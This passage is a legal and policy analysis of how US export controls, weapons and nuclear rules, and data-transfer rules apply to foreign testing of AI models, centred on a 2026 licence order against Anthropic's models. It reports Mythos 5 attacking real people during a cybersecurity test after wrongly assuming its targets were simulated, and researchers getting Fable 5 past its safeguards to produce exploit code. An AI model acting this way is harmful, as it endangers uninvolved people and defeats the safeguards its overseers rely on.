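Some opponents argue that such controls violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are very suspicious of any law that requires people to get government permission before they speak. If sending weights to someone is speech, an export licence requirement is such a law.

The main precedents are encryption cases. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the rule that he needed a licence to export an encryption program's source code. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco agreed with him that the code was speech and the licensing system unconstitutional. But the court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that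 the code's function still matters when a court weighs the government's interests.

Defenders of a control can reply that weights are further from speech than source code. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, whereas no one chose the billions of numbers in a model or can understand them by reading them. The government would be controlling weights for what they do, as it already does with encryption software, which is on the control list "because of its functional capacity, and not because of any informational value". If a court accepted this, it would ask whether the control served an important purpose without restricting much more speech than necessary, and national security would count heavily. The Diffusion Rule also left developers free to publish their weights, so it restricted only private transfers.

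This reply is convincing when a company buys a model to run it, but less so when an inspector examines the weights to learn something from them. If an expert can tell from the weights whether a model represents its users' politics, the weights convey information to that expert. A developer would then have a better argument for showing weights to a safety institute than for selling them to a customer, though this would not make a licence requirement unconstitutional.

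Courts are also more willing to accept a licensing system if it has clear criteria, deadlines and prompt review by a judge. The Export Control Reform Act rules out most of the ordinary ways to challenge an agency in court, and the 1999 panel counted a similar limit among the faults of the encryption rules. The Diffusion Rule's threshold and list of countries were at least public. A letter to a single company is harder to defend on procedural grounds, because the company may have no published standard for judging whether the government has treated it fairly.

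## The June 2026 order against Anthropic and the dispute over British testing

In June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter imposing a licence requirement on two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department lifted the requirement 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it. In September, the White House asked American developers to keep new models from AISI, the British institute, until US agencies had tested them. Reports describe this as a request rather than a licence requirement, but it may have been just as effective.

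### How an "is informed" letter works

An "is informed" letter binds only the company that receives it. BIS does not publish these letters, so customers and foreign governments may learn of one only if the company or a journalist reveals it.

Before 2026, BIS used the letters mainly for chips. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes how BIS fairly regularly sent letters to American exporters of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment about particular customers in China, and often issued public rules afterward. Nvidia received letters in 2025 about some of its products for China, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The letter to Anthropic was much broader because it covered every foreign person in the world.

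BIS can impose a licence requirement through an "is informed" letter more easily than a company can get a licence under it. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review licence applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter does not need their formal approval (S&P Global, 2026).

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. AISI and the US government had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

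Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the finding because every other model Anthropic tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could produce the same demonstration.

The administration took a much more serious view. Rozenshtein recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, compared the result to a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". But according to a source familiar with Anthropic in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the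 White House to shut down* (2026), the company had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat.

The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reposted Bloomberg story, quotes its main sentence. Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" (permission for a particular transaction) before any export, re-export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement expressly included deemed exports. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

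The requirement therefore covered many people inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own staff. A British engineer in San Francisco on a work visa needed a licence, though a colleague with a green card did not. The law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that foreign employees of Anthropic's customers might also reach the models indirectly, through a coding tool or sales platform that passed requests to the models. An American evaluator with one foreign employee could have had the same problem with its testing software.

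The sentence that Bloomberg quoted mentions exports and transfers but not queries. Anthropic still understood the letter to forbid all foreign access, and Mayer Brown reads it the same way. Lutnick's next letter supports that reading, because it allowed certain partners "to access" Mythos 5. They would probably not have needed his permission if he had meant to control only copies of the weights.

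Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers worldwide. Lutnick had not ordered this. American citizens in the United States could lawfully have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to identify them. HSF Kramer notes that the company later changed its privacy policy so that it could collect citizenship information. Inspectors pose much less difficulty, since a developer normally knows who they are and can admit or exclude them individually.

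### The partial release and the lifting of the controls

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to organisations listed in an annex and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

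This exemption depended on a person's employer, whereas the original order depended on citizenship and residence. Under the terms Axios quotes, a Chinese citizen employed by a listed American company could use Mythos 5, but a British official could not unless her institute was also on the list.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. According to some accounts, the department lifted them in July, or only in part, but Anthropic's dated statements contradict this.

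The department attached conditions when it lifted the licence requirement. *Fable is Back*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, quotes Lutnick's letter of 30 June, in which he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, and to work with the government on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable, and future models". The department reserved the right to impose a licence requirement again if circumstances changed or Anthropic did not keep its commitments.

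Anthropic set out its own commitments on the same day, including early access for US government testers to models that matter for national security. It also said it was still coordinating with the government over which foreign partners could have Mythos 5. The licence requirement no longer applied by then, so this coordination was presumably based on the company's agreement with the government.

### The authority over military-intelligence uses

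Lutnick cited section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports of any item subject to the EAR. BIS can do this only when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will go to military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The item does not have to be on the control list, so BIS could use this power even though it was not enforcing the list's entry for model weights.

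The government's case starts from what the models can do. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might obtain them, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. An intelligence service would want such a model, and Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gave the government's concern a factual basis.

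The government could also defend the order's worldwide reach by citing the risk of diversion, in which an item lawfully sent to one customer ends up with another. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a company in a third country, and a licence requirement for China alone would do little to stop him.

Critics reply that the provision concerns particular countries, while the order covered every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. A requirement for all exports of a model to all foreigners also hardly seems limited to "specific" exports.

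Anthropic compared Fable 5 with other models, and if a Chinese model can produce the same exploit, keeping Fable 5 from Chinese intelligence achieves little. But the comparison addresses only what Amazon's researchers obtained. Officials may have feared that someone would find a better way past the safeguards and reach the full abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic said that no tester had found a way to bypass the safeguards broadly, but it expected that somebody eventually would.

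The critics have the better argument about the order's scope, especially for official testers. The risk of diversion is a good reason to check who a foreign user is and how securely they work, but a much weaker reason to require a licence for a known institute of an allied government that had tested the safeguards a few weeks earlier.

### The authority over emerging technologies

Lutnick's other authority was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). It provides for controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. These controls can be interim, and one example in the statute is informing a person that a licence is required. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before.

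In some ways this authority suits the government better. It is not limited to listed hostile countries or to military intelligence. Congress wrote it for technologies that existing controls did not yet cover, and advanced AI is an emerging technology in any ordinary sense of the term.

The weakness is procedural. The statute covers technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process that is open to public comment. Kessler testified that the order against Anthropic neither had nor needed interagency review, because "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the same process as licences. That may well be right for a letter based on the EAR's military-intelligence provision, but it does not explain how the department had identified the two models, or AI generally, as an emerging technology under the statute. ECRA exempts BIS from the general duty to invite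 comments on new rules, but it separately requires the process for identifying emerging technologies.

The department might answer that it invited comments in November 2018 on AI as a possible emerging technology, and that interim controls would be useless if it had to finish a long consultation first. The need for speed justifies acting before a full rule is ready, but it does not clearly justify skipping the identification.

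The government could try to combine the two authorities, taking the worldwide scope from the statute and the fast procedure from the EAR. A court would more likely ask whether either of them authorised the whole order by itself. Both authorities apply only to exports and transfers, so if remote use is not an export, the order could not cover ordinary queries, though that objection would not have helped a foreign inspector who wanted to examine the weights.

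Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS knows which technical features concern it, it could instead publish a control under ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for items that do not yet have a permanent entry on the control list. Developers and foreign testers could then find out in advance whether a model needed a licence.

### The lawsuit and the questions from Congress

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, that its own platform depended on the model, and that the order went beyond ECRA. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked a federal court in Washington to annul the order and said it would seek an injunction.

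Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as its law firm, Spencer Fane, explains in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The court therefore never decided whether the order was lawful. If BIS sends a similar letter to another developer, neither side will have a ruling from this case to rely on.

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. HSF Kramer thinks negotiation may be the more effective strategy for other companies too, which is plausible if a company mainly wants its product back within weeks. But if every developer negotiates, the courts may never settle the question. Foreign testers are even less likely to bring a case. Unlike Legion, which could point to a contract and lost business, AISI tests models by voluntary agreement. The British government would also have strong diplomatic reasons not to sue the Commerce Department.

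Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) contains twelve questions. The members asked whether the department had followed the statutory process for emerging technologies, what tests its finding was based on, and whether unrestricted models had the same capability. They also asked when officials had first warned Anthropic and what the company would have to do to get the requirement removed. They requested answers by 26 June, and the partial release happened that day.

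Kessler's testimony in July answered only some of this. He denied that the order was based on a phone call, and would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the government had evaluated the risks of disseminating the model. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he referred them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing body. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the original and improved safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Their reported agreement makes the missing explanation more conspicuous, but it doesn't prove that the order was unnecessary, since strong safeguards can still fail.

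Kessler expected the government to write more rules on the release of advanced models. For now, he pointed to an executive order of 2 June, under which developers may voluntarily show a model to the government up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, but Kessler added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow this process. BIS still has no general rule on foreign access to AI models, so developers have to judge for themselves how voluntary the review is.

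### Whether AISI lost access in June

AISI very probably lost its own access to the two models in June, although no published account confirms or rules it out. AISI is a foreign person under the EAR, so from 12 June Anthropic needed a licence to let it use either model. Anthropic also said it was removing access "for all users", although it might have handled a testing arrangement separately from its commercial service. The partial release probably made no difference to AISI, because Anthropic described the approved recipients as US organisations.

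Any interruption to British testing was short. AISI was running Mythos 5 in its own cybersecurity tests in July, when the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. They saw similar behaviour in models from other developers. Shutting AISI out would also hurt the United States, because American agencies and companies can use findings like these.

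### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September without first giving AISI access. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations got access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that Anthropic gave no public reason. British officials suspected that American companies were becoming more protectionist to suit the Trump administration.

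Some evidence suggested that foreign testers were not losing access to American models in general. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release that same month. The European Union's cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks, though it did not get access to Mythos 5.1 either.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before developers shared the models with partners, and had followed this policy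 for every new frontier model.

The stated aim is reasonable for a model that is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. If American agencies see it first, they can repair their own systems before more people learn what it can do. But this justifies only a limited delay, and AISI's results are most useful before a release, while the developer can still change the model. If the US review took up all the time before release, a request to wait would have the same effect as a refusal. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, also argued that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, so an American review might not fully replace a British one.

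The White House's request to Anthropic is well attested, but its role in the company's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 remains an inference. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far. Anthropic said in its announcement that only a set of US organisations had the model, and that it was coordinating with the government to add international partners. The company declined to comment, and the reports do not establish that the request came before the decision.

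The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had since changed its mind. Developers could again give AISI early access without displeasing the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately answered Reuters' questions about the report. If it is right, developers may share their models but don't have to.

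### Prohibitions, licence requirements and requests

None of these measures legally prohibited British testing. Under the June order, Anthropic could have applied for a licence on AISI's behalf, and Lutnick explained how in his letter. But the order lasted 18 days, longer than AISI's whole test of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

After 30 June, Anthropic and other American developers could lawfully agree to show a model to a foreign institute, but a new letter might require a licence before the inspection took place. A careful developer would presumably provide for this in its contract with the evaluator, and might hesitate to let an inspection depend on foreign staff it could not quickly replace.

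An informal request creates no legal duty, so a developer can refuse it without breaking the law. But it also has no official text specifying which models and forms of access it covers or when it ends. A tester cannot apply for an exception, and there may be no formal decision to challenge in court. The public learned of the September request and its reported reversal only through the press.

Government requests can still work about as well as orders. On 26 June, the day Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Mayer Brown notes that OpenAI did this at the government's request. Only Anthropic was under a licence requirement, yet both companies ended up giving their newest model only to customers known to the government.

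Anthropic had a further reason to comply in September. In June it had promised to work with the government on future releases, and Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments. It is unclear whether sharing Mythos 5.1 with AISI against the government's wishes would have counted as a breach, but doing so would have risked another order that cut off Anthropic's foreign customers as well as AISI.

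## Weapons and nuclear information in model testing

An inspection may need approval from the State Department or the Energy Department as well as the Commerce Department. The State Department controls weapons and information about them under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and the Energy Department controls much nuclear information. Both wrote their rules with missiles and reactors in mind, but a test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon may produce information that the rules protect. A developer could therefore be free to send its weights to a foreign institute but still need a licence to discuss a test result with the institute's staff.

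### What the ITAR control

The ITAR apply to "defense articles", which are the items on the State Department's US Munitions List, and to related services. Information can also be a defense article if it is "technical data". The current definition, in the eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data*, covers information required to design, produce, operate, repair, test or modify an item on the list. It also covers classified information about such items, inventions under a government secrecy order, and software directly related to a defense article. It excludes scientific principles commonly taught in schools and universities, general descriptions of a system, and information in the public domain.

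The eCFR's *§ 120.32 Defense service* defines a "defense service" to include helping a foreign person design, test, operate or use a defense article, in the United States or abroad. The State Department requires approval for such help even if the American giving it relies only on public information. An engineer who coaches a British official through testing a military AI model may therefore be performing a defense service, even if everything she tells him is public.

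"Release" means nearly the same in the ITAR as in the EAR. Under *22 CFR Part 120*, it includes any inspection of a defense article that reveals technical data to a foreign person, and the exclusion for encrypted data is similar. But the ITAR do not exempt object code from deemed exports as the EAR do, so arguing that weights are like object code would not help a developer here.

### Nationality and the proscribed countries

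Under the EAR, only an inspector's most recent citizenship or permanent residency matters. Under the ITAR, releasing technical data to her counts as an export to every country where she has ever been a citizen or is now a permanent resident. A release to a British inspector who used to be a Chinese citizen is therefore also an export to China under the ITAR.

Section 126.1 of the ITAR sets a "policy of denial" for certain countries, including China. The State Department intends to refuse all applications for these countries, apart from stated exceptions for some of them, and most licence exemptions are unavailable. Even a proposal to transfer a defense article to these countries needs approval, and anyone who knows of a proposed or actual transfer must report it to the department immediately. The department could not change its policy on China on its own, because a 1990 act of Congress suspends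 munitions licences for China unless the president reports that an exception is in the national interest.

In the text of January 2025 that FindLaw reproduces, the policy applies without exceptions to Belarus, Burma, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela. A longer second group has limited exceptions. Russia, for example, keeps one for government space cooperation. The list changes fairly often:

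- Nicaragua joined it in March 2024, under the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024).
- Cambodia left it in November 2025, under the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025).
- State ended its embargo on Ethiopia in May 2026, as Goren and O'Casey (2026), in *From Denial to Due Diligence*, report, and promised a rule to take the country off the list.
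- A further rule in September 2026 updated the country entries again, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

A developer with a mixed team of inspectors would have to check the list shortly before they arrived.

Since 2024 an exemption has let authorised users in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States exchange most defense articles and services without a licence. The State Department made it final in December 2025, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Trade with Australia and UK Further Liberalized* explains. AISI could benefit only if it were an authorised user. Even then, the exemption does not cover information about biological agents, one of the subjects AISI most needs to test.

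### General-purpose models

The weights of an ordinary commercial model are very probably not a defense article. The State Department, with the Defense Department's agreement, decides what belongs on the Munitions List based on what an item is and does. The buyer's intended use does not settle the matter by itself, so a chatbot sold to the general public does not become a defense article just because an army buys it. Many entries cover only software "specially designed" for a listed purpose, and software developed for general use is exempt. But the developer has to prove this with documents from the time of development, such as design papers or marketing plans.

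The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 fits this reading. Items that only the State Department controls are not subject to the EAR, so Commerce must have assumed that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were not on the Munitions List.

State can, however, add a general model to the list through Category XXI, which holds items that have no entry elsewhere on it, if the model gives "a critical military or intelligence advantage." A model as good at hacking as Mythos 5 might qualify. Listing it would be much harsher than the June order, because showing the weights to a Chinese citizen would fall under the policy of denial and an inspector's former citizenships would start to count.

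A developer unsure whether its model is on the U.S. Munitions List can ask the State Department to decide, through a procedure called commodity jurisdiction. The department gives a preliminary response within ten working days. If it has not made a final decision after 45 days, the developer may request expedited processing. A developer would therefore have to apply long before an inspection.

### Models built for the military or trained on controlled data

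A model that a company builds for a military customer may itself be on the Munitions List. Category XI(b), for example, covers software specially designed for intelligence purposes that analyses the electromagnetic spectrum and produces information from it. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2026) extended this wording until August 2028, because exporters might otherwise think that intelligence-analysis software was no longer controlled. A model trained specifically to pick out enemy radar in intercepted signals would probably be covered, and its developer would need the State Department's approval before letting a foreign inspector examine it.

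Letting foreign inspectors query such a model over the internet would also be legally risky for the developer. Under the EAR, the developer can argue that a remote user receives no part of the model. That argument is not enough under the ITAR, because helping a foreigner test or use a defense article can itself be a defense service. It is less clear whether the ITAR restricts access without any help, but few evaluators could manage without the developer's staff.

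The State Department has not said whether the weights of a model trained on controlled technical data also contain technical data. Suppose a company fine-tunes a general model on the maintenance manuals of a fighter aircraft. The manuals are technical data, so a foreign inspector may not read them without approval. It is unclear whether the inspector would also need approval to see the weights.

There is a reasonable argument that model weights count as a defense article if the model was trained on controlled technical data. Technical data count as a defense article when stored "in any physical form", and so do other items that reveal them. A defense article also stays under control after it is built into an item that is not on the U.S. Munitions List. Language models can repeat some passages of their training data word for word, so a model that recites a controlled manual on request is storing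 that manual.

However, most of what a model learns from a document is not a copy of it. Training slightly changes billions of numbers, and nobody can identify which ones hold a given page. The rule on incorporation seems to have been written for a component that remains identifiable inside a larger machine. If any trace of controlled data made the whole model a defense article, a single controlled manual in a dataset of trillions of words would put a chatbot on the Munitions List. The State Department is very unlikely to have intended that result.

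The word "reveal" offers a sensible middle position, in which the weights are controlled if someone can extract technical data from them. But this test is awkward for inspections, because an inspector who can retrain the model or study its inner workings may extract text that an ordinary user could not. The same weights might therefore be harmless to show to one person but not to another. A developer also can't prove that nothing is recoverable, so its safest course is to keep controlled data out of the models it expects foreigners to inspect and to train a separate version for the military customer.

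### Controlled information in prompts and answers

A model's answers may be controlled even if the model itself is not on any export control list. The definitions of technical data and technology depend on what the information is about, not on whether an engineer or a model produced it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests by the Law Reform Institute, an American non-profit, on public models from four leading US developers. The testers worked with an expert who had previously analysed for the State Department whether items belonged on the Munitions List. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one weapons category, and the testers did not need any tricks to get past safeguards.

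Nobody in the tests built anything from the answers, so it is unknown whether they were right. A plausible but useless design is arguably not "required" for making a weapon. But somebody has to read an answer to find out whether it is useful, and the best-qualified reader may be the foreign inspector.

A developer cannot assume that a model's answer is public because the model learned from public text. A model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no one has published, and a private answer to one user does not publish it. The ITAR also define the public domain by a list of channels, such as bookshops, public libraries, patents and open conferences, so information on a website may be "published" under the EAR but not in the public domain under the ITAR.

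According to an article in Just Security, the exporter is most likely the company that runs the model, since it decides who gets access. Civil penalties apply even to an exporter who did not knowingly break the law. In an inspection, the exporter can be an evaluator rather than the company, for example when an American evaluator emails a transcript to a colleague in London.

The form of access matters a great deal for weights but little for a model's answers, because the inspector sees them whether she works in the developer's office or from abroad. Inspectors are also more likely than customers to see controlled information, because they often test early versions with weaker safeguards and ask about weapons.

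Universities and arms companies use technology control plans to manage a similar risk among their own staff. These plans set out who may see what and require screening, training, logs and audits. A developer could extend such a plan to visiting inspectors. This would make accidental releases less likely, but the developer would still need a licence if an inspector had to read the controlled answers.

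### Foreign experts in biosecurity tests

The clearest conflict between export law and safety testing concerns biological weapons. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) points out that many leading biosecurity experts are citizens of Canada, Britain or EU countries, and that American developers and their contractors want them on evaluation teams. Khawam and Schnabel work at the Law Reform Institute, so their warning is not independent of the institute's model tests.

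An evaluation can produce an export at several points. Experts first write questions and longer tasks to test how far a model could help someone through the stages of making a biological weapon. These questions may contain controlled information. The model then answers, and the team records what it provided and how easily its safeguards failed. Finally, the team discusses the results with the people who must fix the safeguards. If a Canadian team member reads controlled information at any of these points, that is a deemed export to Canada.

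The EAR cover unpublished information about how to produce certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. The ITAR cover agents designed or modified for military purposes, and the related technical data. One evaluation might involve both kinds of information and need permission from two agencies for each foreign member of the team.

Getting permission can take a month or more, while developers want to finish their tests within weeks. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, a developer must then delay the release, exclude foreigners and get a worse test, or break the law. In October 2025, OpenAI told the White House that export controls were one of the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for a general authorisation to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

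How serious the problem is depends on which regulations apply. Under the EAR, certain biological technologies need no licence for the 43 members of the Australia Group, which coordinates export controls on chemical and biological weapons. The group includes most Western allies, so many Canadian and British experts would not need a licence. A licence exception also allows some transfers, for official use, to foreign agencies and international organisations that work with the United States or its allies on biodefence. AISI might qualify, but a private evaluator could not use the exception for commercial work. The EAR therefore mainly obstruct experts from countries outside the group, such as China and Brazil.

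The ITAR cover much less biological information but almost always require a licence for what they do cover. Both agencies can approve repeated transfers to named foreigners over several years. Such an approval would suit an institute that tests every new model, but it wouldn't help a developer that finds halfway through a test that it needs a particular specialist.

The EAR also forbid US citizens and other US persons anywhere in the world from providing services they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think a good-faith safety test does not break this rule, which seems right because the tester is trying to prevent such weapons. But BIS had not confirmed this when they wrote, and the penalties for breaking the rule include prison.

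They propose that BIS and State issue guidance confirming that genuine evaluations do not break the rule on US persons, explaining which licences to use, and setting deadlines for decisions. They also propose two narrow exceptions, one in each set of regulations, for approved organisations that test models with foreign specialists. These organisations would have to screen their staff, keep records for the government and accept audits. They want the agencies to treat chemical, radiological and nuclear tests in the same way.

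The guidance would take few resources and should be uncontroversial. The exceptions carry more risk, because they would let weapons information reach foreigners without case-by-case review. Bloomfield and colleagues would limit that risk by admitting only foreigners from low-risk countries. This is reasonable for voluntary testing among allies, but it would not help an agreement between rivals, because the exceptions would exclude inspectors from rival countries.

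They also see a benefit in the present law. Developers may be exporting illegally if their public models give controlled information to foreign users, so they have a legal reason to find out what controlled information their models can produce. There is little public evidence on how often export law has stopped or weakened a test. AISI has continued to test American models, but its published work does not show whether it avoids asking for controlled information or relies on export licences.

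### Nuclear information

A separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, governs nuclear weapons information. The act creates a class called Restricted Data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. Information leaves the class only when the government declassifies it.

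Most government information becomes secret when an official classifies it. Restricted Data are often called "born secret" because they are classified from the moment they exist, even if a private person works them out. On a literal reading of the Atomic Energy Act, a model could generate Restricted Data from public physics. The courts have never settled whether the government may enforce the act that far. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb based largely on public sources, but it dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

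A foreigner can see Restricted Data only as the Atomic Energy Act authorises, which in practice means under an agreement between governments, such as the one under which Britain and the United States have shared nuclear weapons information since 1958. A company's consent is not enough, and neither is an ITAR licence, because the ITAR prohibit such transfers unless the Act authorises them. Even an American evaluator needs a security clearance. A developer that wants a serious test of nuclear weapons knowledge therefore has to let cleared officials write the questions and mark the answers. Those officials might tell a foreign inspector only whether the model passed, and the inspector would be unable to check the result.

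The Energy Department's regulation 10 CFR Part 810 covers American assistance to foreign nuclear activities, including transfers of unclassified technology for reactors, nuclear fuel and enrichment. It also applies to transfers to foreigners inside the United States. The department has authorised most such transfers in advance for a list of partner countries that includes Britain. Transfers to other countries, such as China, need specific authorisation, as do transfers of the most sensitive technology, such as enrichment, to any country. Public information is exempt. A British inspector could therefore probably read a model's detailed answers about running a power reactor, but a Chinese inspector might need specific authorisation first.

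### Military AI under other countries' export lists

Outside the United States, many export controls follow lists agreed by the 42 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Britain, Russia and most EU countries are members, but China is not. In a 2026 analysis for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, Kolja Brockmann finds that these lists can cover AI as software or technology, but that many governments are unsure how to apply them.

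Military software and technology have their own entries, called ML21 and ML22. Software is generally controlled if its maker "specially designed or modified" it for a listed item. Technology has to be "required" for the item, in much the same sense as under the EAR. Brockmann applies these tests to the stages of building a model:

- Basic learning algorithms have so many uses that they would usually fail the "required" test, even if the finished model were controlled.
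- Raw training data do not enable much by themselves. The more someone selects and labels them for a military purpose, the stronger the case for control becomes.
- A finished model is easier to classify if it gives a particular weapon a particular ability.

Arms companies often commission their own training data, which makes its purpose easier to prove. The purpose of an off-the-shelf model is harder to prove, because the same product may be used in a weapon or an office. Governments can also control unlisted items destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. Brockmann suggests that governments publish their interpretations of "required" and "specially designed", and add entries for specific sensitive uses of AI.

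For inspectors, the largest difference from American law is probably that European export rules have no general equivalent of the deemed export. They generally depend on whether software or technology leaves the territory. A French company could often show a military model to a foreign inspector in Paris without making an export, if French secrecy law allowed it, but would need a licence to send the same model to the inspector's office abroad.

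## American and European limits on sending personal data abroad

Export controls don't cover most training data, but the data include personal information about many people, which other laws protect. Until recently, no US law stopped a company from sharing lawfully collected personal data with partners abroad, as Mayer Brown's *Cross-Border Transfers of American Personal Information Carry Heightened Regulatory, Litigation Risks* (2026) points out. Two US measures now restrict what personal data recipients in China and a few other countries can get. The European Union restricts transfers to almost every country outside it, including allies, so a Japanese inspector may have more trouble seeing training data in Paris than in San Francisco.

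### The Justice Department's data security rule

The US Justice Department (DOJ) wrote its data security rule, 28 CFR Part 202, to keep hostile governments from obtaining large collections of data on Americans. The rule took effect on 8 April 2025, and its last requirements followed that October, according to *Act before the notice arrives* (Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz, 2026). The rule names six "countries of concern": China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The eCFR's *Determination of Countries of Concern* had the same list in July 2026.

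The rule restricts access by these governments and by "covered persons". DOJ's *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data*, the text of the regulation, defines these to include foreigners who live mainly in one of the six countries, or who work for one of their governments or for a company based in one of them. A foreign company is covered if it is based in one of these countries, or if their governments or other covered persons own at least half of it. DOJ can also designate anyone it believes is controlled by one of these countries.

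Unlike under export controls, citizenship alone does not matter. A Chinese citizen who lives in Paris and works for a French evaluator is not a covered person. Anyone in the United States, even on a short visit, counts as a US person unless DOJ has designated them. But a developer cannot invite a Chinese official to California just to collect the data, since DOJ gives a very similar case as an example of illegal evasion. An official on a genuine on-site inspection would have a better argument that the access was lawful, but his ministry would still receive whatever he reported.

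The rule mostly applies to "bulk" data. DOJ measures the quantity over the previous 12 months, across all covered dealings between the same two parties:

| Kind of data | Counts as bulk above |
|---|---|
| Human genetic data | 100 people |
| Related biological data, such as large-scale protein analyses | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans and voiceprints | 1,000 people |
| Locations precise to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 devices |
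| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked personal identifiers, such as a name with a passport number | 100,000 people |

If a dataset combines several kinds of data, the lowest of their thresholds applies. The rule covers anonymised and encrypted data, so removing names from health data does not exempt it. No minimum quantity applies to location data for certain government sites, or to sensitive data that a seller markets as being about government staff.

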